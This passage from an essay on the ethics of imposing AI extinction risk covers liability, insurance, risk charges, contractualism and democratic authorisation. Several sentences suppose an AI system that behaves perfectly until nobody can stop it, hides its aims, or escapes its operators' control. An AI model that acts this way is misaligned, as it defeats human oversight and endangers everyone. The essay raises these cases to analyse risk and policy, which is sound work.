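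A commenter on Weil's proposal argued that the prospect of bankruptcy would deter a company even if its assets didn't cover the damage. This is plausible when a near miss is likely. But once the damages exceed everything a company owns, it saves nothing by making its system slightly safer. A company worth $500 billion reaches that point at an extinction risk of about 1 in 160,000. If its system carries a 1-in-10,000 risk, halving the risk would still leave it bankrupt.

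The last row describes a more serious problem. Weil conceded in the same discussion that his framework wouldn't work very well if developers expect near misses to be rare. Many people who fear extinction are worried about an AI system that behaves perfectly until nobody can stop it, and such a system would give no warning.

Developers might also prevent near misses without preventing the catastrophe. The formula partly guards against this, because reducing small accidents without reducing N leaves total punitive damages unchanged. But a developer that eliminates small accidents pays nothing. Weil admits that liability could reward companies for getting rid of warnings, which is why he wants courts to give so much weight to how closely an injury is tied to the larger risk.

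In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) adds that courts have never used punitive damages in this way and that doing so may be unconstitutional. He also expects courts' estimates of the risk to vary so much that companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

### Making insurers decide

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. A company could train or release a system only if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford. This would help if the company's leaders underestimated the danger.

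But the insurer wouldn't have to pay for extinction either, so it has no financial reason to charge for that risk. If it also expected few near misses, it could sell the policy cheaply. Trout answers that some survivable disasters have the same causes as extinction, so precautions against them should reduce both risks. That seems reasonable for a system that sometimes escapes its operators' control, but less so for one that hides its aims.

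Trout thinks requiring a $100 million policy with many exclusions would achieve little. He would instead make the few leading developers carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, including biological weapons attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. He would also forbid them to use insurers that they own and that cover nobody else.

Insurers Trout spoke to might cover a few hundred million dollars, for 6% to 10% of the sum insured. He expects the ordinary market to fail much above $500 million, so he wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they don't, the government could force insurers to form a pool. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, but the shortage of cover he describes seems real. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*,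 also describes insurers as withdrawing from AI risks.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar shortage of insurance for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from a reactor accident, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026). The act also caps the industry's liability at the amount of insurance available to it (*Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

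Victims can therefore expect payment even if the operator goes bankrupt, and operators have a reason to monitor each other. But the government set its own fee at a fixed rate per unit of each plant's maximum power output. Trout points out that the only safety measure this could have encouraged was building a smaller plant.

A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would adapt the industry's shared layer to AI. If a disaster cost more than one company could pay, its rivals would cover the excess, and the riskier ones would pay more. The proposal suggests estimating each company's risk from figures such as computing power and AI revenue, which seem to measure a company's size better than how careful it is.

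Pooling can't raise the limit by much. Two layers worth $13.5 billion would compensate for 1,350 deaths, and taxpayers would bear any further loss. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks what would justify using public money this way. Governments fund compensation for vaccine injuries because vaccination protects the public, but it isn't clear that a private AI product does.

### Funds and charges

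Victims can claim from a no-fault fund without proving that anyone was careless. The American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, for example, gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout thinks funds like this are the worst form of insurance for encouraging care, because a careless company pays the same rate as a careful one. He would accept them only alongside strict regulation.

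A charge based on risk would avoid that problem. In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee before every large training run. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the chances of various disasters in a regular survey. They would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too. To stop developers from understating the risk to save money, the government could ignore each developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

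Of the five schemes, only this one makes a developer pay for extinction risk even if no accident happens. In the 1-in-10,000 example, the full fee would be $8 trillion. No developer could pay that, so the fee would work as a ban until someone built a safer system. At a risk of 1 in 10 million, the fee would be $8 billion, which a large company might pay.

The fee depends on a probability that nobody can check. An estimate of one in a billion gives a fee of $80 million, and an estimate of 10% gives $8 quadrillion. Trout's survey could get experts to report their beliefs, but those beliefs might still be wrong. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that every policy on AI risk needs such an estimate. This is true, but some policies need a much less exact one. A regulator can ban a system after judging only that the risk is too high, without the specific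 probability needed to set a fee.

### What lawmakers have proposed

American politicians have shown much more interest in ordinary liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new AI rules, although legal experts say there are few precedents on who must pay when an AI agent causes harm. Existing law gives developers some reason to avoid smaller accidents, but almost no reason to avoid extinction beyond their own wish to survive.

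In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Both proposals deal with harm that has already happened. Charging for a catastrophe that hasn't happened would be a much larger change, and Weil himself thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make it. In the European Union, Tran notes, lawmakers revised the general product liability directive but never adopted a proposed AI liability directive.

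### Careful developers and fair treatment

A scheme can make developers more careful without being fair to the people they endanger. It deters developers if they expect to pay enough, but it compensates people for the risk only if they receive the money.

Weil's damages are mainly a deterrent. If the patients in his clinical trial lost $100 million in total, a patient who lost $1 million through an injury of average relevance would receive $800 million of the $80 billion. The other eight billion people, who were exposed to the same extinction risk, would get nothing for it. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* suggests sending part of such awards to an AI safety fund, which would at least spread the benefit.

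Insurance and nuclear-style pools can both compensate survivors of an accident and make companies more careful, if the premiums reflect how careful each company is. A no-fault fund is fair to injured survivors but does little to make companies careful. None of these pays people for being exposed to a risk of extinction.

A risk charge could compensate people before a catastrophe. Trout would spend the money on AI programmes in the public interest, including safety research, which might make everyone safer but wouldn't compensate them for the remaining risk. If the government instead divided the $8 trillion equally among eight billion people, each would get $1,000 before the launch. American workers receive about that much for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, so many people might consider it fair. But the US government would have to send about 96% of the money abroad, which is hard to imagine.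 And the method wouldn't work for a 10% risk, which someone like Clara wouldn't accept for any payment.

Paying someone a fair price for a risk does not mean she has consented to it. Under a charge, Clara gets $1,000 whether or not she wants the deal, and a developer that has paid may think it has bought the right to endanger her. Hayenhjelm's paying bully makes the same mistake. Legislators could make this mistake less likely by forbidding the largest risks and charging only for smaller ones, so that no company could pay for permission to impose the largest.

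## Fair exchange of risks and justification to each person

Under a risk charge, Clara gets $1,000 whether or not the arrangement makes sense from her point of view. Hansson and T. M. Scanlon think people in her position are entitled to a justification, though not to a veto. Hansson thinks the justification has to show that she gets a fair deal from all the risks that people in her society impose on one another, while Scanlon thinks it has to show that nobody could reasonably object to the principle behind the act.

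### Hansson's rule in five steps

Hansson uses a gas leak in a chemical factory to show what is wrong with simply adding up risks. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Or the manager can release the gas outdoors, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas leads to ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still release the gas, because sending one man to a likely death would be unfair to him.

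He then looks for a rule that protects individuals without letting them block everything, and gets there in five steps:

1. You may expose someone to a risk if it brings a greater benefit to anybody. A polluting factory could then endanger its neighbours as long as the rest of Sweden profited enough.
2. You may do it only if she herself gains more than she risks. Hansson gains nothing from strangers driving around Stockholm, so he could stop them.
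3. You may also do it if several people bear the same risk as part of a system from which she gains on balance. This allows driving, but people can exchange only one kind of risk for the same kind.
4. The risks may differ, as long as the whole system of risk-taking works to her advantage. Suppose you live near a factory whose product you never use, and a stranger lives near the factory that makes something you do use. If he uses the product made near you, each of you bears a risk for the other.
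5. The system must also be equitable. Otherwise a society could give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society.

Hansson's final rule permits exposing a person to a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits that person. Hansson adds that such a system overrides the person's right not to be put at risk but does not cancel it, so that person presumably keeps a claim to have the risk reduced where possible.

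### Driving, AI and public dividends

Road traffic can benefit even a woman who has never driven, because lorries deliver her food and she may one day need an ambulance. A reviewer on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, thinks it may be too strict to condemn risks that are reciprocal and have widely shared benefits. To make the system equitable, a town might also need pavements, speed limits and a fair way to decide which streets get heavy traffic.

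For AI, the result depends largely on what we count as the system. Suppose a year of life is worth 6 to Clara now and would be worth only 2 outside society. The running example's project would reduce her prospects to 5.8. If the system is modern technology as a whole, it still works greatly to her advantage with the project included. But almost any single risk could pass this way, because the benefits of electricity and medicine would outweigh it. It seems better to ask what Clara would lose if we removed one risky activity and kept the rest. Removing motor traffic would end her food deliveries, whereas removing the project would return her prospects to 6.

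It also matters who gains. Suppose everyone consumes the same amount today, and the project triples average consumption but all the gains go to a tenth of humanity. Those people would consume 21 times as much as before, but everyone else would face a 10% chance of death and gain nothing, so the project would clearly fail Hansson's rule.

If governments divided half the gains equally as a public dividend, everyone's consumption would at least double. This would be enough for Anna, who needs 1.95 times her present consumption to accept the risk, but not for Bruno, who needs three times. Dividing all the gains equally would triple everyone's consumption, which is just enough for Bruno. Clara would accept tripled consumption only if the risk were below 6.9%, so even this division wouldn't make a 10% risk worthwhile for her. Cheaper goods and better medicine count as much as cheques under this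 rule, so a developer wouldn't have to share its profits if people gained enough in other ways.

An exchange is also hard to call equitable when a few thousand people choose the size of the risk, the amount of safety work and the launch date, and everyone else receives whatever those few thousand decide to share. The rule includes no explicit right to take part in the decision, but Hansson's objection to ready-made proposals suggests he would want one.

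If we judge Clara's advantage by her own values, one person like her is enough to make the project fail the test. This is close to a veto, except that a hold-out who would really gain from the project could not use it to demand more money. If we judge her advantage by what most people in her position would value, the project might pass, but somebody would have to overrule her about what is good for her own life.

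### Scanlon's test

According to Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Roughly, a person can reasonably reject a principle if it burdens her more than some alternative would burden anyone else. Merely refusing to agree is not enough, and wanting $8 billion for a signature is not a reasonable ground for rejecting a principle.

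The law professor Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, discusses one of Scanlon's examples. A man is trapped under live transmission wires and in severe pain. A television station can free him now by interrupting a World Cup match for twenty minutes, or leave him in pain for an hour until the match ends. Scanlon thinks the station must free him now even if hundreds of millions of people are watching, because we should compare the man's complaint with each viewer's one at a time, and no viewer loses anything as serious as an hour of severe pain.

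But Scanlon also thinks a company may build new transmission towers to improve reception if it takes adequate precautions and the builders consent, even though the work will probably injure some of them just as badly. So he treats a risk of injury differently from an injury that is happening now, and contractualists disagree about how to explain the difference.

### Prospects or final outcomes

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante reading, on which we compare people's prospects under each principle. On this reading, the ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly have little to complain about, because a tiny chance of injury is a smaller burden than travellers would bear if nobody could fly.

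On the ex post reading, we compare the final outcomes we can foresee, so the ten or so people debris will hit have the strongest complaint. Suikkanen writes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that Scanlon originally defended this reading.

Fried objects to both the ex ante and the ex post readings. When benefits and risks are spread evenly, a policy that improves each person's prospects usually also produces the greatest total benefit. Ex ante contractualists would then approve much the same policies as a cost-benefit analyst, which defeats their purpose. Ex post contractualists would forbid nearly everything, because almost every useful activity eventually kills someone. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the ex post reading as viable, but accepts that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities and that its supporters need to answer this objection.

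A case from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz challenges the view that known harms should get their full weight while uncertain ones are discounted. A hundred labourers are working in a field with an unexploded mine. A bystander can disarm it, but he will certainly catch pneumonia. If he doesn't disarm it, one labourer will suffer an injury ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Each labourer has a one-in-100 chance of that injury, so each one's discounted complaint is only a tenth as strong as the bystander's. The view therefore seems to allow him to leave the mine where it is, which is hard to believe. Fried objects to treating certain harms as a special category at all. Even someone who fires a gun at another person's head can't be certain of killing him, because the gun might misfire.

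Endörfer argues that even if ex ante contractualists can justify a risky practice to everyone beforehand, they can't explain why its victims should receive reasonable compensation for the harm they suffer.

The ex post reading needs a defence too. Suppose Jane agrees that rescuers should save five people rather than one, and later learns that she is the one who won't be saved. Fried asks why her later complaint should defeat her earlier agreement, given that both are hers. Contractualists want to justify principles to real individuals, but that aim doesn't settle whether to ask those individuals before or after they learn how they will fare.

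### When everyone dies or nobody does

Each person under the flight paths has a one-in-a-million chance of injury, while the chance that debris hits somebody is more than 99.99%. The two readings conflict because these chances are so far apart. In the running example, both chances are 10%.

This makes the ex ante reading much less embarrassing. Nobody would be sacrificing ten strangers so that other people can fly, because no one would profit from anyone else's death. No uncompensated victims would live among the winners either.

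On the ex ante reading, the project lowers Clara's prospects from 6 to 5.8, but a ban would deny Anna a rise from 6 to 6.39. If we can compare these numbers, Anna has the stronger complaint, and Clara can't reasonably reject a principle that allows the launch. The project could therefore pass Scanlon's test even though it fails Hansson's rule. A contractualist could reply that missing out on wealth is less serious than being put in danger by somebody else, even when the missed gain is larger, but that reply relies on a baseline in which the project does not go ahead.

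An ex post contractualist can no longer say that somebody will certainly die. They could discount each outcome by its probability. Everyone would then have a 10% chance of an overwhelming complaint and a 90% chance of none, and the verdict would depend on their prospects, as it does on the ex ante reading.

The other option is not to discount burdens at all. Fried quotes Scanlon as refusing to discount them "by the probability that there will be anyone who actually" bears them. A possible death then counts as much as a certain one, so the launch seems forbidden. But it would seem just as forbidden if the chance of extinction were one in a billion, and this version of the view gives no reason to prefer a 5% risk to a 10% one.

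*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third reading, which discounts complaints by objective risk rather than by what people know. If a finished AI system contains a fatal flaw, the objective chance of disaster may be close to 100%, and if it doesn't, close to zero. Everyone would have either a very strong complaint or almost none, and nobody would know which until further tests on the system. A developer would therefore still need a rule for how to act without knowing which is true.

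### An ambulance without brakes

In a pair of cases that Fried discusses, the philosopher Frances Kamm thinks a town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills, which improves everyone's chance of survival. But she thinks the town may not agree in advance that a driver won't brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if braking would mean the five patients die. At that moment the agreement is no longer in the pedestrian's interest, and the pedestrian may take back her consent.

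Fried doubts that the pedestrian should be able to withdraw from a policy that was in her interest when she agreed to it, since her withdrawal would leave five others to die. AI presents no such conflict, because once a system starts to kill everyone, stopping it is in everybody's interest, including that of the people who were most eager to launch it. So if a developer could build a reliable way to stop its system and didn't, people could reasonably object on either reading. If nobody knows how to build one, the developer has to justify launching a system that everyone may soon want to stop, with no reliable way to do so.

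### The student and the patient

People who are already dying may have the most to gain from a launch. Suppose the project could also produce a cure for one fatal disease. A healthy 20-year-old student has 60 years left, and a patient with the disease has one year left, or 40 if the cure reaches her in time. This example leaves out consumption and assumes that a launch that goes wrong kills everyone immediately.

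A 10% risk shortens the student's life expectancy by six years. If a successful launch were sure to cure the patient, her life expectancy would rise from one year to 36, so a ban would deprive her of 35 expected years and she would have by far the stronger complaint. If the cure had only a 10% chance of reaching her, the ban would deprive her of about 3.4 years, and the student's complaint would be stronger. The two complaints are equal when the chance is about 17%. Whose complaint is stronger therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI would produce cures, as well as on the risk of extinction.

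But comparing complaints one at a time can lead to an absurd conclusion. Imagine that one more day of testing would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, and that an immediate launch could cure a patient who would otherwise die tonight. The student would lose three expected years if the developer launched today, while the patient would lose 36 if it waited. The patient's complaint is stronger than any healthy person's, so this method seems to require launching today. Yet waiting would prevent 400 million expected deaths, and only about 170,000 people die in a day.

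One response is to let the number of people harmed count. Francis objects that the ex ante reading gives too much priority to identified people over statistical ones. He argues that many serious harms can together outweigh a somewhat more serious one, though no number of trivial harms can. He concludes that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of many people suffering serious harm rather than save a few people who would certainly suffer the same harm. This view would justify the extra day of testing.

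A contractualist could also reply that the student's claim not to be killed is stronger than the patient's claim to a cure, even if the patient has more years to lose. This reply still compares individuals, but it reopens the dispute about killing and failing to save. A contractualist who gives neither reply seems committed to launching today.

### What contractualists can say against extinction itself

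Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons to think extinction would be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and inflict psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, which rest on objections from people who are killed or who have to live knowing that humanity is ending. The first two are excluded because people who never exist can't object and civilisation is not a person.

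On this view, people would do nothing wrong by freely deciding to have no more children if nobody suffered as a result. An AI that killed everyone would still wrong eight billion people. But the end of humanity would add little to each victim's complaint, so contractualists would consider a disaster that left a few thousand survivors almost as bad. A developer also can't appeal to the unborn to justify the risk. If they have no complaint about never existing, they have none against a ban that prevents AI from making their lives possible.

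Psychological trauma from fearing the launch counts as a harm even if it succeeds, because people who spend years in that fear may give up on having children or on work that would take decades to finish.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to Finneron-Burns and Frick by disputing the assumption that merely possible people can't be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to exist. If possible people have such claims, extinction is far worse than Finneron-Burns allows. But couples who decide against another child would then owe that possible child a justification, and contractualists would have to explain why the child's complaint is so easy to answer.

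A contractualist may be able to object to the end of humanity without appealing to the unborn. Many living people want their grandchildren, their language or their life's work to outlast them, so they can object on their own behalf rather than civilisation's. People who have died might have a claim too. According to Western University, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns is now studying whether we have an obligation to our ancestors to preserve the species.

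Contractualism can also make preventing extinction look less urgent than other good causes. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* argues that a contractualist donor should favour the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, because a net may do a great deal for one child, while a donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion does very little for any one person. But this argument doesn't help a developer whose project would raise every person's chance of death by ten percentage points.

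### Who decides what is reasonable

Hansson and Scanlon would both condemn a project that put everyone at risk and enriched only its owners. They would presumably also condemn a developer that skipped cheap precautions. Both verdicts are definite even without a precise estimate of the risk.

The verdict is less clear if the developer is careful and shares the gains. Suppose another year of safety research would reduce the risk from 10% to 9%. Scanlon would allow the launch only if the developer had taken adequate precautions, so we have to decide whether precautions are adequate without that year. A cost-benefit analyst would compare the 80 million expected deaths from the extra percentage point of risk with the deaths that a year's delay might cause. Fried doubts that contractualists have any other way to decide how much care is enough. If she is right, they can't judge whether precautions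 are adequate without adding up gains and losses, which they set out to avoid.

The same dispute arose over lockdowns, when some philosophers wanted governments to use contractualist reasoning instead of cost-benefit analysis to weigh lives against livelihoods. In *Trading off lives and livelihoods*, Bognar argues against using contractualist reasoning for that purpose.

"Equitable" is just as open to disagreement. A dividend might give everyone the same sum, or give more to the poor, or more to the young because they have more years to lose. The student, the patient and Clara could agree on every probability and still favour different rules, but the same launch date must apply to all three.

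## Collective authorisation by voters and governments

The student, the patient and Clara want different launch dates, but only one date can be chosen. Democracies settle disagreements like this by voting. Parliaments approve airports and power stations over the objections of nearby residents, and most objectors accept the decision even if they still think it was a mistake. If a fair public decision can overrule people about an airport, perhaps it can also replace the eight billion individual permissions that no developer could collect.

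### Elections, a prohibition and assemblies

Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. He thinks AI companies would need this kind of consent even if nobody died, because their success would transform work and most of society. In August 2025 he wrote that neither such elections nor such informed voters existed.

A year later, AI had at least entered the campaigns. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres played a prominent role in major American races before the midterm elections. But a candidate can win votes by opposing a data centre without having a view on extinction.

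On 22 October 2025 a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon called for a ban on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised their Statement on Superintelligence. The statement says the ban should not be lifted without both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories.

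Under this proposal, a system would need support from both the public and scientists, so voters alone couldn't approve one that most scientists thought unsafe. The statement doesn't define "broad" or "strong", so a large majority might be enough and Clara could still be outvoted. But most scientists would have to expect the project to be safe, so her remaining risk would presumably be far below 10%.

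The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says it is not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description fits the condition about scientists better than the one about the public, because voters could refuse even a perfectly safe superintelligence if they didn't want machines to replace them at work. Experts' estimates of the danger range from almost nothing to more than 95%, so a scientific consensus could take a long time.

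In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call for more than a single vote. They want people to deliberate together first and to have equal power over the result. Experts on human extinction would submit their policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies and then to a wider pool of ordinary citizens, who will bear the risk.

Cremer and Kemp give several arguments for this. The survival of the species concerns everyone, so anyone who excludes some people's views needs a compelling reason. Diverse groups can also solve problems better than more expert groups whose members all think alike. And voters restrain extreme plans, since they are unlikely to accept a catastrophe that could kill a large part of the electorate. Cremer and Kemp are criticising researchers who would take large risks to reach a technological utopia, but the same arguments apply to companies.

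### What a majority can authorise

Suppose 60 people in a village want a bridge and 40 don't. If the 40 get their way, each of their votes has counted for more than each vote on the other side. Majority rule avoids this, which gives the losers a reason to accept the result. They can also expect to win other votes, and if the bridge turns out badly they can campaign to pull it down.

People who lose a vote on an extinction-level risk have still had an equal say. But if the AI is launched and causes extinction, they will have no later vote to win, and nobody will be able to reverse the decision. A vote to wait is just as final for a patient who dies before AI delivers a cure, but the surviving voters could still change their minds.

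People who vote for a launch would at least face the danger themselves, unlike a majority that puts a waste dump in somebody else's valley. This is a real safeguard, but even when the chance of death is the same for everyone, a patient with a year to live has much less to lose than a student with sixty.

A majority also can't authorise everything. A town can't vote to take a kidney from an unwilling resident, even to save a life. The philosopher John Locke argued in 1689 that people who form a political community agree to accept the decisions of its majority. But he denied that a legislature could have arbitrary power over its citizens' lives. He reasoned that people can give a legislature only the powers they have themselves, and that nobody has arbitrary power even over his own life.

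Conscription is the best counterexample, because elected governments have forced unwilling people to risk death. Of the 16 million Americans who served in the Second World War, most were drafted and about 2.5% died. Defenders of the draft usually say that losing the war would have been worse, and hardly anyone would defend drafting people to make the rest of the country three times richer.

By that standard, the running example is a poor case for overruling the unwilling, because it offers them only more consumption. A launch that would prevent a worse catastrophe is a better case, provided voters have good evidence that it would do so and no safer way to prevent the catastrophe.

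A country could require more than a bare majority, as many constitutions do for amendments. But even under a two-thirds rule, a worldwide vote could overrule nearly two billion adults. The patient could also complain that the rule is biased against her, because her side would need twice as many votes to win as the student's.

How often people vote also matters, because supporters of a launch have to win only once. Suppose a country votes every year on whether to launch, and each vote has an independent 10% chance of passing. Over ten years, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%.

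### Whose vote it would be

In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. But they had no vote on Temelín, a Czech nuclear plant near their border, which started up in 2000. Most of the world is in the same position with AI, exposed to a risk from countries where they cannot vote. Americans are about 4% of the people exposed, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out the other 96%.

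Those people might not vote as Americans would. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, notes that in the same study, people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful. A worldwide vote might therefore suit developers better than an American one. But people can feel positive about AI products such as translation apps without accepting a 10% chance of dying.

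### What Americans tell pollsters

A small change in a question's wording can shift people's answers a lot. Roser (2026) therefore compared five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, and in all five more Americans were negative about AI than positive. One of these surveys was by the Pew Research Center (2026). Pew also asked about the pace of AI in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked about this too, and Labow (2026) describes its results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question about human survival.

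| Poll of US adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 people | How fast is AI developing in the US? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 people | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, 37% equally both |
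| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |

The share of people who think AI is moving too fast appears reliable. Pew's poll, in which 16% said they weren't sure, found almost the same share as AP-NORC's. The AP-NORC figure has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, and 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in that poll held this view.

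Most people who want AI development to slow down don't want it to end. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. These results count against the prediction in Truthdig's opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that voters would probably end the whole effort.

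The Future of Life Institute published its own poll of Americans with the statement. In the poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because the 95% presumably includes people with no opinion.

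None of these questions specifies a probability of extinction or a benefit to weigh against it. Someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in two might both say they are "very concerned", and the second might still accept the risk if they were dying.

A pollster could describe the running example to a sample of people, telling a third of them that the risk is 0.1%, a third that it is 1% and a third that it is 10%. If about the same share accepted each risk, we would learn little from the answers about how much risk people will accept. The pollster could also easily check Häggström's guess that most people would dismiss such a question as crazy.

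### Why a poll is not permission

Even a well-designed poll in which most people accepted the risk wouldn't authorise a launch. The answers of the 2,140 people in the AP-NORC sample are good evidence of what other Americans think, but nobody appointed those people to decide anything. Respondents can expect nothing to happen as a result of their answers, unlike jurors, who know that somebody may go to prison if they vote to convict. The pollster chooses the question, and respondents can't propose a different one or hear the other side before they reply.

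Many voters haven't thought much about AI. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, told 80,000 Hours that AI is not front of mind for the general public. When Pew offers "not sure" as an answer, as many as a fifth of people or slightly more choose it on some questions. Opinions like these could change a good deal during a campaign.

For the same reasons, a poll showing public opposition doesn't amount to a public decision to stop. But it is good evidence against a developer's claim that the public already supports its work, and a developer that relies on people's presumed agreement can't ignore them when they say they disagree.

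### Routes to a public decision

Some people in the industry now want governments to control the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law for the leading AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. It would also require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

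This would let someone who answers to voters, at least indirectly, say no. That is a large improvement on leaving the decision to private companies, which Carlsmith thinks should never have such power. But a regulator's choice not to block a training run is weaker authorisation than public approval. A legislature could go further and forbid the run unless elected representatives voted for it.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to carry out a decision rather than for any particular decision. Those means matter because voters who choose to slow down will achieve little if their government can't tell whether other countries are slowing down too. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump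 opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage.

A referendum would let people decide directly. The Zwentendorf vote shows that a referendum can stop a dangerous technology even after it has been paid for and built. But voters could only answer yes or no, and Hansson objects to letting people only accept or reject ready-made proposals.

Members of a citizens' assembly can discuss alternatives to the proposal. Organisers usually choose ordinary people by lot, give them time to question experts and ask for recommendations. According to Cremer and Kemp, people who study an issue this way often become more concerned and readier to act, and climate assemblies have recommended sweeping changes to policy and law. However, an assembly's members are few and unelected, and whoever picks the experts can influence the result.

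Ireland dealt with part of this problem by using both methods. An assembly of 99 citizens considered the country's abortion law in 2016 and 2017, and a national referendum on changing it followed in 2018. This is close to the sequence Cremer and Kemp recommend, and it seems the most promising model for a single country's decision about AI.

Only something like a treaty could cover everyone exposed. Cremer and Kemp mention an encouraging precedent. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a convention that prohibits the military use of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research since 1976. But a treaty records only the consent of governments, many of which were not freely elected. If each state had one vote, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people would count as much as India's 1.4 billion. States that refused to join would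 also remain free to build dangerous AI.

### Ignorance, capture and paralysis

Critics of all these routes can say that the public doesn't know enough to decide. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion research, describes awareness of AI as growing but uneven.

Large groups can still judge well even if each member knows little. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote in a large group is very likely to be right if voters judge independently and each has a slightly better than even chance of being right. With 10,001 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 51% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 49% of the time.

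A common misunderstanding could make a large electorate almost certain to get the answer wrong. Voters also don't judge independently when they have all heard the same advertisements. Häggström's demand for informed voters is therefore essential to his proposal.

Engineers know more than voters about whether an AI system might escape control, but they have no special knowledge of whether a cure for ageing is worth a 1% chance that everyone dies. Experts also disagree about the probabilities.

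Another worry is regulatory capture, in which companies steer the regulator that is supposed to restrain them. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used this term for Amodei's plan. The suspicion is reasonable because large companies can afford risk assessments that would ruin a small rival, but much depends on whom the rules would restrain most. An expensive licence for every developer would mostly protect the leading companies, including Amodei's own, while a power to block the largest training runs would mainly restrict them.

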